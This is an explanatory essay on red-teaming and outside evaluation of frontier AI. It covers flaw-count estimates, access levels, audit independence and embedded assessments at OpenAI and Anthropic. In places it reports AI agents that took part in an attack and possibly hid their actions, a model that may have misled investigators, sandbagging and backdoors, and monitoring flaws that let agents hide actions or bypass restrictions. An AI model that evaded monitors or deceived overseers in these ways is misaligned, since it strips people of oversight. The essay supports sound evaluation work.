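Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Testers can use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the number of flaws in a model if two teams search the same version without sharing notes.

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in the coding assistant, another finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The first team found 4 of the second team's 10, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, its 12 flaws imply a total of 30:

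N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (12 × 10) / 4 = 30

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws each team found, and m is the number found by both. Together the teams found 18 different flaws (12 + 10 − 4), so about 12 have not been found. The estimate is rough because these numbers are so small. With three shared flaws the estimated total would be 40, and with five it would be 24.

The formula assumes that each team is as likely to find a flaw the other missed as one the other found. But some flaws are easier to find than others, and teams with similar training and tools find the same ones easy. Both teams therefore find more of the same flaws than they would by chance, which raises m and usually makes the estimate too low.

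Suppose the assistant has 60 flaws. Each team has a 50% chance of finding each of 20 easy flaws and a 2.5% chance of finding each of 40 hard ones. On average, each team finds 11 flaws and the two lists share about 5, which gives an estimate of about 24 flaws in total, little more than the number of easy ones. The teams have found 17 different flaws, so they would conclude that about seven remain, when the true number is 43.

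Automated searchers may be especially alike. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents proposed ways to stop models from telling users what they want to hear, and 98% of the proposals used the same published technique. Those agents were fixing flaws, but agents looking for flaws might have equally similar ideas. The estimate is more useful when the two teams have different backgrounds and methods.

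The estimate can also be too high. If one team studies the assistant's database work and the other its web pages, they will find few of the same flaws even if both have found nearly everything in their own areas. The overlap will also look too small if the teams describe one flaw in different words and nobody notices. The organisers therefore need to give both teams the same scope and agree on what counts as a single flaw. A bounty programme should also keep duplicate reports, even if it pays only for the first, because they are needed to count m.

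### Deciding when to stop

Most searches end when the time or money runs out. That is easy to plan, but it doesn't show how many flaws remain. Testers could instead stop when new kinds of flaw become rare, for example after 100 hours without one. But they may have stopped finding new kinds only because they have exhausted one method or become tired, so before ending the search they should bring in a new tester or tool and see whether more turn up.

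Planted flaws offer another check on how much a search has missed. One of Anthropic's agents found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. If a search with that success rate also found 14 natural flaws, and these were as easy to find as the planted ones, there would be about 20 natural flaws in total, with about six still unfound. Natural flaws may well be harder to find, in which case more would remain.

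If tasks are sampled at random, testers can use the *Good-Turing estimate* to work out the chance that the next task will reveal a new kind of failure. If six kinds of failure each occur exactly once in 1,000 tasks, that chance is about 6/1,000, or 0.6%. Testers who keep checking the estimate and stop as soon as it looks good will give false assurance more often than they intended. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents an upper limit on this chance that allows for stopping based on the results so far. The limit's usefulness depends on how testers define an "unseen" failure. For example, a developer may not want to count a failure as new if an existing safeguard already stops it.

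Repeated testing will eventually find everything under some conditions, but it may take a very long time. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) considers a fixed set of N flaws, each with at least a chance ε of being found in every round of testing until somebody removes it. The chance that any remain after t rounds is at most

N(1 − ε)ᵗ

With 30 flaws and a 5% chance per round, testers need 125 rounds to bring this limit below 5%. If the chance is 0.1%, they need about 6,400. If there is a flaw that no available method can find, ε is zero and more rounds of the same testing give no guarantee.

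A developer can combine these rules by setting a minimum search effort in advance, then continuing until a fresh team using different methods finds no new severe flaws. It can stop earlier if the flaws already found are serious enough to prevent deployment, but it should search again after repairing them.

### Reporting an empty search

"Our red team found no serious flaws" could describe an afternoon's work by two people or three months' work by 20 specialists. This invented report on the coding assistant gives enough detail for a reader to tell which.

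| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective and version | Find cases in which the assistant misleads customers about its work; release candidate of 3 March |
| Effort | Six testers, 480 hours, $9,000 of model use |
| Coverage | Web, database and spreadsheet work in English and Spanish; no jobs longer than a day |
| Methods tried | Manual exploration, two automated agents and a review of 600 transcripts |
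| Out of bounds | No access to training data, no tests on customers' systems |
| Check on the search | Found 5 of 8 planted flaws |
| Open leads | Two odd results that the testers could not reproduce |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls the check on the search a positive control: testers first try their procedure on a model known to have the problem. Let q₁ be the chance that the search reports the problem in a model that has it, and q₀ the chance that it does so in an acceptable model. After an empty search, the odds that the model has the problem are

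new odds = old odds × (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular problem, and the search never raises false alarms. If the search finds the problem 35.5% of the time when it exists, like the basic agent in AuditBench, finding nothing lowers that probability to only 39%. A search with a 90% success rate would lower it to 9%. The reduction is smaller if the model under test recognises the search and hides the problem better than the reference model did.

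Testers can also exaggerate their effort by counting it wrongly. A red-teamer who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one search, which Kaur, of a security company's research lab, would count as a single trial. Even in a fixed test, similar prompts provide less information than independent ones. With the correction Kaur uses, 520 prompts in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would be worth about 274 independent prompts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

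Readers also need to know which questions the testers could not pursue. Goyal and colleagues point out that the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

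## What outside evaluators need: access, information, time and money

An outside evaluator can run only the tests that the developer's terms allow. Someone who can message the coding assistant can find out whether it misuses a password it comes across, but would need training records to find out whether the developer had accidentally rewarded this. The tests also take time, money and people with the right skills.

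### What each kind of access permits

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model from information about it and time to study it. They describe three depths of model access. With *black-box* access, evaluators send the model inputs and read its outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of its workings and some ability to change it, and *white-box* access adds a full view. Each kind of access or information makes different tests possible:

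- *Querying the model before release* lets evaluators look for dangerous abilities while the developer can still act on the results. Those who have to wait for the public version may find that usage limits prevent them from running enough tests.
- *Raw reasoning*, the unedited chain of thought, helps evaluators tell a refusal or deliberate underperformance from a lack of skill.
- *A version without refusals* shows what an attacker could do after getting past the model's safety training. If evaluators can also switch the developer's filters on and off, they can measure how much protection the filters add.
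- *Further training* on the evaluators' own examples can bring out hidden abilities. It matters most when customers can train the model too.
- *Internal activations* allow evaluators to use probes, which may detect deception or sandbagging that the model's answers don't reveal.
- *Training data* helps evaluators predict what a model may have learned. A large share of text on computer break-ins, for example, would be a reason to test that skill closely.
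- *Internal records*, such as the developer's test reports and red-teaming transcripts, let evaluators check its claims and look for things it missed. Some developers disclose much less than this. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

Grey-box access can also save a lot of work. A model chooses each word, or piece of a word, according to a set of probabilities, which evaluators can sometimes see as logarithms (*log-probabilities*). Suppose the assistant has reached a point where it uses the stray password one time in 10,000, and doing so always starts with the same word. An evaluator who sees only the output would need about 30,000 tries from that point for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. An evaluator with log-probabilities could read the figure for that word, −9.21, in a single try:

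e^(−9.21) ≈ 1/10,000

This is harder when the behaviour could start in many different ways, because the evaluator has to find them all and add up their probabilities.

### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice commits companies to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including everything in the previous one.

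| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, checkpoints, raw reasoning, a version without refusals, filters on or off | Further training on the evaluators' data, control over how the model chooses words, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | All activations, gradients (which show how small changes would affect the output), further training towards a goal the evaluators define, direct access to the filters |
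| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and tools, statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work and perform | Detailed tool configurations and settings, descriptions of internal test methods | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
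| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with significant jumps in ability | Models with step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

At AL1, evaluators could test how far a version of the assistant that doesn't refuse requests gets into the simulated hospital network. At AL2, they could also train a copy on a few worked examples of break-ins and check for the sudden improvement that suggests a hidden skill. At AL3, they could build a probe from runs where the assistant was trying and runs where they had told it to underperform, then use it to check the assistant's ordinary failures for signs of deliberate underperformance.

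Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum under the EU Code and AL2 matches the state of the art, though they acknowledge the Code is open to interpretation. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers because it is unlikely to create serious security risks, and existing safeguards could probably reduce any that remain. Companies had already provided many parts of it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, had given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safeguards, with details of how they worked. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a model with private weights.

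Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead rank audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The audits they propose cover the whole company, so auditors would also need governance records, interviews with staff and information about how the company uses its computing power. At the lowest of the four levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The group thinks the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even with white-box access to a model, an evaluator could still fall short of these levels, for instance because the company was using a different model internally.

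### Three simulated audits

Negotiations over an audit tend to be about access to the model, but auditors also need data and computing power. More of one resource might make up for less of another, and Goyal and colleagues simulated three audits to find out when this works. In each, they trained a small neural network, or probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the target model the probe had access to, how many queries or replies it could use, and how large it was, as a measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

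At the lowest level of access, the probe used only the model's answer. The next level added the numerical scores or probabilities behind the answer. Later levels added the model's *hidden layers*, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output.

The first audit estimated the *fairness gap*, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

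gap = |average for group A − average for group B|

If a model approves 60% of one group's loan applications and 45% of another's, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smaller probes. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

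The gap in approval rates between groups depends only on the model's outputs, so seeing inside the model does little to make up for a shortage of queries. An auditor who simply compares approval rates near 50% estimates the gap with a standard error of about 0.5 with two queries per group and about 0.1 with 50 per group.

In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to an input other than the one the auditor had sent. The developer chose the most similar input that produced the opposite answer. Goyal and colleagues measured detection with the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

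With access to the answer alone, the probe scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, adding the numerical score behind the answer raised this by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by a further 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The resulting average of about 0.69 is well above guessing but far from reliable, though it includes probes with very little data. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but mainly when the probe had access to more than the answer. The layer nearest the input may have helped because it retained details of the input that later layers had lost.

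The third audit tested whether a probe could detect when a language model was lying. The audit used four public models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Other researchers had told these models to answer some true-or-false questions deceptively. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction to lie.

Most of the benefit of access came from the first hidden layer the probe could see, the one nearest the output. It raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 example replies and no hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 examples and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 examples.

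The benefit also depended on the model. With the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so full access could add much more for Mistral. For Mistral, more examples could make up for hidden layers the probe couldn't use. A rule based on tests of Gemma might therefore give auditors of another model too little access.

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model gives a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, the scores for Llama and Mistral were slightly below 0.5. More training examples often made this problem worse, probably because the detectors learned features of the original lies that the new ones did not share.

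### What the simulations say about real audits

The first two audits used classifiers with five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters, trained on artificial data. Their results illustrate the plausible principle that an auditor needs access to wherever the relevant evidence is, but the exact numbers don't transfer to a frontier model. The lie-detection models were much closer in size to commercial ones, but they told most of their lies in response to an instruction. When a coding assistant hides a mistake on its own, its behavior may be more like the unfamiliar lies, on which the detectors did badly.

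The simulated auditors also had an advantage that real ones often lack, because the researchers knew the correct answers and could train the probes on them. Some published charts show only the run, out of 64, that scored best on the test data, and a real auditor could not select a run that way. But the probes had no access to weights or training data and could not choose their next question based on the last answer. A better method might achieve more with the same resources. None of the audits measured a dangerous capability such as hacking.

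The results still matter when auditors negotiate access. If a developer won't reveal a model's activations, an auditor studying fairness could ask for more queries instead and lose little, but an auditor who suspects the developer of substituting answers could not accept that trade. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful about such trades. They argue that some flaws, such as *backdoors* (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers), are very hard to find from the outside even with the full training data. Both groups could be right, since the value of a trade depends on what the auditor is looking for.

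### How long evaluators get

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues noted that GPT-4 was evaluated for six months before release. That was the whole testing period, and any one outside team may have had the model for less time. Anderljung and colleagues called for at least six months of outside scrutiny for frontier models, and more as the risks increased. For comparison, new medicines and aircraft designs can undergo several years of testing.

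Later evaluations were often much shorter. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days, about four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any company had given outside evaluators longer than that.

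With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only the obvious problems. They have to rely on existing tests because they lack the time to design new ones, and they can't adapt their software to the model or rerun tests that went wrong. Suppose evaluators have five working days with the coding assistant. They spend two days connecting it to the hospital network, two days running the attack and the last day reading the records, which show that a faulty tool blocked the assistant at the first step. They have learned almost nothing about its ability, and they have no time to run the test again.

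A hurried evaluation like this can be worse than none if the developer then announces that independent experts found no evidence of danger. Readers may assume that a thorough search took place, and the developer may feel less need to do one. Anderljung and colleagues warn that badly designed outside scrutiny can create a false sense of security. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators rushed through certification because of commercial delivery schedules. The rush contributed to two fatal crashes.

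Giving evaluators more time means the developer must provide staff to support them for longer and may have to delay the launch. The developer may also keep changing the model during the evaluation, so that the version the evaluators know best is not the one released. One solution is to give evaluators early checkpoints for most of the work and reserve the last few days for repeating the most important tests on the final version. The number of evaluators also matters, since three people working for 20 days provide 60 days of labour, three times as much as one person.

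### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation that followed the attack on Hugging Face shows how these limits combine. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The original plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August.

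They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The agreement excluded five other questions: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how OpenAI planned to fix the problem.

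The investigators could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, so its own researchers could not use it either. This is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant nobody could rerun the events with one detail changed to find out what had caused them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report.

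In other respects, the access was generous. OpenAI provided about 1,300 agent transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and the investigators spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

The extra visits improved the findings. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. That sample was useful for studying attackers but couldn't show how many agents saw the plans and stayed out. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they attacked anyone. The investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the records, was part of an agent's name and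 not a stage of the agents' project, as they had thought.

Even six days was far too short for people to read the evidence. If each transcript contained two million tokens, the whole set would be about two billion words, which would take one person about 65 years to read full-time. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

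METR stands by its main conclusions and praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders early. But the terms fell short of the thorough investigations METR has called for, in which researchers could run every model involved. According to The Decoder, researchers would ideally also remove parts of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changed.

### What evaluators get now

Access had been improving before the attack. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that between March and June it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also gave METR some unpublished information, such as how they used those models themselves.

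In November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that the terms vary widely. Apollo is to work inside OpenAI for four months, much longer than the 20 days in the EU Code. But OpenAI can withhold information for security, trade secrecy or technical difficulty. Transluce may use only models and documents that OpenAI approved in advance. Goodfire is to have "deep access" to internal models and systems so that it can monitor training. The announcement doesn't define "deep access", but the phrase suggests white-box methods.

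METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed in October. It had said independent researchers should ideally have much the same access to code and computer systems as an employee studying the same questions. That would include the training code, so that they could build their own experiments without asking for each dataset. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". According to Mother Jones, many AI researchers have pointed out that the evaluators don't appear to have it.

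### Money and scarce expertise

Much of the money for independent evaluation comes from philanthropists and governments. METR relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free computing credits from them. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund charitable work. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the project raised about $38 million for a joint programme between METR and the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR.

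Other organisations that measure AI progress rely on similar donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. In 2023, the UK government gave a larger initial sum, £100 million, to the taskforce that became AISI.

These sums are large for charities but small compared with the cost of the work. METR's $17 million would cover the computing for about 42 investigations like the one in August, with nothing left for salaries. Free credits from developers reduce the computing cost, but they also let the developer limit how much testing an evaluator does.

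Salaries may be the harder problem, because the people best able to test a frontier model are often those its developer most wants to hire. Elizabeth Barnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, says the main constraint on METR's work is hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that fundraising limits hiring because AI companies' pay has risen so fast.

Some of the expertise evaluators need is hard to find even with enough money. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators need to understand both the pathogens and efforts to stop such weapons from spreading. Anderljung and colleagues note that only a few government bodies may have this expertise. No single team can cover biology, cybersecurity, machine learning and every other relevant field. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations form partnerships or hire specialists for parts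 of the work. This would help an evaluator that needs a virologist for two weeks a year, but several evaluators may want the same virologist if rival companies release models in the same month.

### Why developers limit access, and what could help

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. A thief who stole a copy of the model from an evaluator's computer could remove its safeguards and use it for any purpose. Even partial access can expose trade secrets, since researchers have shown how to work out details of a model's size and design from log-probabilities. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally pass useful knowledge from one to another. Training data can contain personal information, and test transcripts may include details of pathogens or ways to defeat safeguards.

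Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use. *Structured access* lets evaluators run agreed kinds of analysis through an online interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For example, an evaluator could submit a probe and receive its scores. For more sensitive material, evaluators can work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and records of every file an evaluator opens reduce the risk further.

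Newer techniques could let evaluators and developers work together with less trust. A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer that can run an evaluator's test on a developer's model without revealing the test to the developer or the model to the evaluator. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove a statement, such as that a test produced a certain score, without disclosing the data behind it. The evaluator would still have to judge whether the test was good. These tools are not yet ready for routine use on frontier models because they are cumbersome to operate or too slow for such large calculations.

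Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise records that are too sensitive to share. The August investigation is a reason for caution, because its AI agents often left out the most important findings. The investigators could check the agents' work against the original transcripts, which an evaluator who received only a summary could not do. The developer could reduce this problem by letting one member of the evaluation team read a random sample of the originals on site.

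## Who chooses, pays and directs the evaluator, and who publishes

The developer that gives an outside evaluator access usually also chooses the evaluator, sets the questions and has a say in what is published. Brundage and colleagues note that companies typically settle these terms in individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and that companies can substantially influence the work's timing, scope and publication. Even an evaluator with excellent access can therefore produce a misleading report.

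### Four controls

In their 2023 paper on external scrutiny, Anderljung, Thornton Smith and colleagues define independence by four controls that a developer must partly give up: the selection and pay of evaluators, the scope and methods of their work, their access, and what happens to their findings. They follow *Outsider Oversight* (2022), in which Raji, Xu and colleagues drew lessons for AI from audits in other industries. Each control can skew a result even if no one lies, but a developer can't give them up entirely because it has to protect its secrets and its customers' data.

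A developer that chooses its own evaluator can get a low score without asking anyone to go easy, because it can stop hiring the evaluators that report higher ones. Suppose five honest evaluators would measure a coding assistant's success rate in attacking a simulated hospital network at 22%, 27%, 32%, 37% and 42%, because they use different harnesses and token limits. The developer's threshold for adding extra safeguards is 30%. If it hires the evaluator that was easiest on its last model, it will probably get 22% and release the assistant without those safeguards. The highest figure is likely to be the closest to the truth, since low scores often come from too little elicitation.

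A developer that controls the scope could ask the evaluator to test only whether the assistant refuses requests in English to attack hospitals. A reported refusal rate of 99% would be accurate, but readers might take it as evidence about other languages, or about what the assistant can do once somebody gets past the refusals. Control over access can mislead readers in a similar way. An evaluator that receives only the version with refusals will truthfully report that the assistant never got into the network.

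When developers control which findings are published, readers can get the wrong impression of how common serious problems are, even if every published report is correct. If 30 out of 100 assessments find a serious problem, and developers end half of those 30 before publication, readers see 85 reports, of which 15 describe a serious problem. The rate appears to be 18% instead of 30%.

The best-known case of an auditor with a conflict of interest is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after hiding large debts in its accounts for years. Arthur Andersen would have risked both fees by objecting, but one scandal isn't enough to tell how an auditor paid differently would have behaved.

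### An experiment with pollution auditors

Better evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many factories to hire a private firm each year to measure their pollution. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the bill. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

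- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements, which they called *back-checks*.
- In the second year, they also linked the auditor's pay to accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was about 59%. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some firms audited factories under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained only by some firms being more honest than others.

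The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the fall. An accurate report is useful mainly if somebody acts on it, and here the factories knew that the regulator would see the true figures and could punish them.

Letting a client choose and pay its auditor can lead the auditor to misreport even a simple physical measurement. An AI evaluation involves many more judgements, such as which harness to use and how to score runs in which the model cheats, so an evaluator could favour the client without recording any false numbers.

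Back-checks would also work for many AI tests. If a second team repeats one test in five, chosen at random, and an evaluator has misreported ten tests, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of those ten is checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But the second team needs the same model checkpoint, harness and settings, and chance variation between runs can make the results differ even when both teams report honestly. Open-ended searches are harder to check, though the second team could still confirm the reported flaws and read a sample of the logs.

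Random assignment is harder to apply to AI testing. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do the same job, but only a few companies develop frontier models and only a few organisations can test them. A random draw might assign biologists to test a model's hacking skills. A central body could instead draw from a short list of qualified teams for each subject, though some subjects might have only one such team.

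AI evaluators also face a different kind of pressure. Gujarat's auditors were businesses that depended on their fees, while METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies. But METR can't study an unreleased model unless the developer lets it in, and it could lose that access by displeasing the developer. Paying evaluators from a central pool would not remove this risk. And because the Gujarat experiment changed how auditors were paid, selected and checked all at once, it can't show how much any one change would help alone.

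Brundage and colleagues recommend related protections for AI audits. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between audit organisations and AI companies would have to wait before starting the new job. A non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, would oversee the auditors. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. That is a reason to look for evidence such as the Gujarat experiment as well as expert opinion.

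### Evaluators inside the company

In an *embedded assessment*, an evaluator works from inside the developer, with access to some internal systems, documents and staff. Inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production have long worked on site. METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer, Anthropic, in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents.

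The visit uncovered several flaws that Anthropic had not known about. In one, changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to examine it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic could have built a copy of the system for METR to test remotely, but METR would have struggled to verify that the copy matched the original, which changes often.

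A second exercise, at OpenAI, had similar results. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August, separately from their investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. They found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified the fixes.

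Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before an embedded assessment begins. They focus on risks from a company's own use of AI.

| Question | Options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on those agents' permissions, model alignment | All three at a minimum, and more later |
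| How do they gather information? | Computer systems, staff, documents | Access equal to that of employees doing similar work, with reasons given for any refusal |
| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
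| What terms govern it? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all of these in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with the evaluator in editorial control |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually government if the company fails to act |

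None of the seven questions is mainly about who selects and pays the evaluator, though independence is one of the terms to agree on. Some of the options also fit poorly with the recommendations. For example, Charnock and colleagues mention an exit clause that could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also allow the selective publication described above.

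An evaluator negotiating alone may accept poor terms because it fears that the developer will invite another evaluator instead. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation organisations, has tried to set common minimum operating conditions for access, independence and transparency through its standard, AEF-1. If every credible evaluator insisted on these conditions, a developer could not avoid them by switching evaluators. If only some did, the developer could choose one of the others, and readers would need to know which evaluators had worked under the standard. Charnock and colleagues note that the Forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and outlined conditions for making them credible.

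### The terms of OpenAI's first pilots

OpenAI chose all four evaluators for the pilots it announced on 16 November 2026, and they do quite different work.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine oversight and whether anyone would notice | Code, data, training results and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | Two reports, subject to redaction |
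| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's monitors | For the alignment work, checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |
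| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The assessments vary in length as well as subject. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's pilot will last six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. They have not settled the details of that second assessment, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement to return.

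Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, which covers their computing costs and provides their equipment and workspace. METR is in a similar position. Goodfire's position is less clear, and Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy it, which could give it a reason to stay on good terms. Goodfire's independence hardly matters to OpenAI's researchers, who want to find faults in training, but it matters more to outsiders who want to know whether OpenAI's models are safe.

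OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and it can screen them for security and confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Such screening is reasonable when visitors will see valuable secrets. But a developer could also use it to exclude its most persistent critics, and outsiders couldn't tell unless the evaluator published how many people the developer had rejected and why. Evaluators can screen their own staff too. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from taking part in evaluating it.

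The evaluators have more freedom over methods. OpenAI earlier described its work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing in which teams apply their own methods. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests. But both must work within boundaries that OpenAI has agreed to. METR's first assessment would not cover a smaller training run, even if that run produced a worse failure.

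Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else at the company approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. It also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Requiring confirmation protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but employees may be less willing to mention a problem if they know their employer will hear about the conversation.

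OpenAI can ask both Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports, including evidence for their conclusions. It has agreed not to ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Both evaluators can tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report what extra access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

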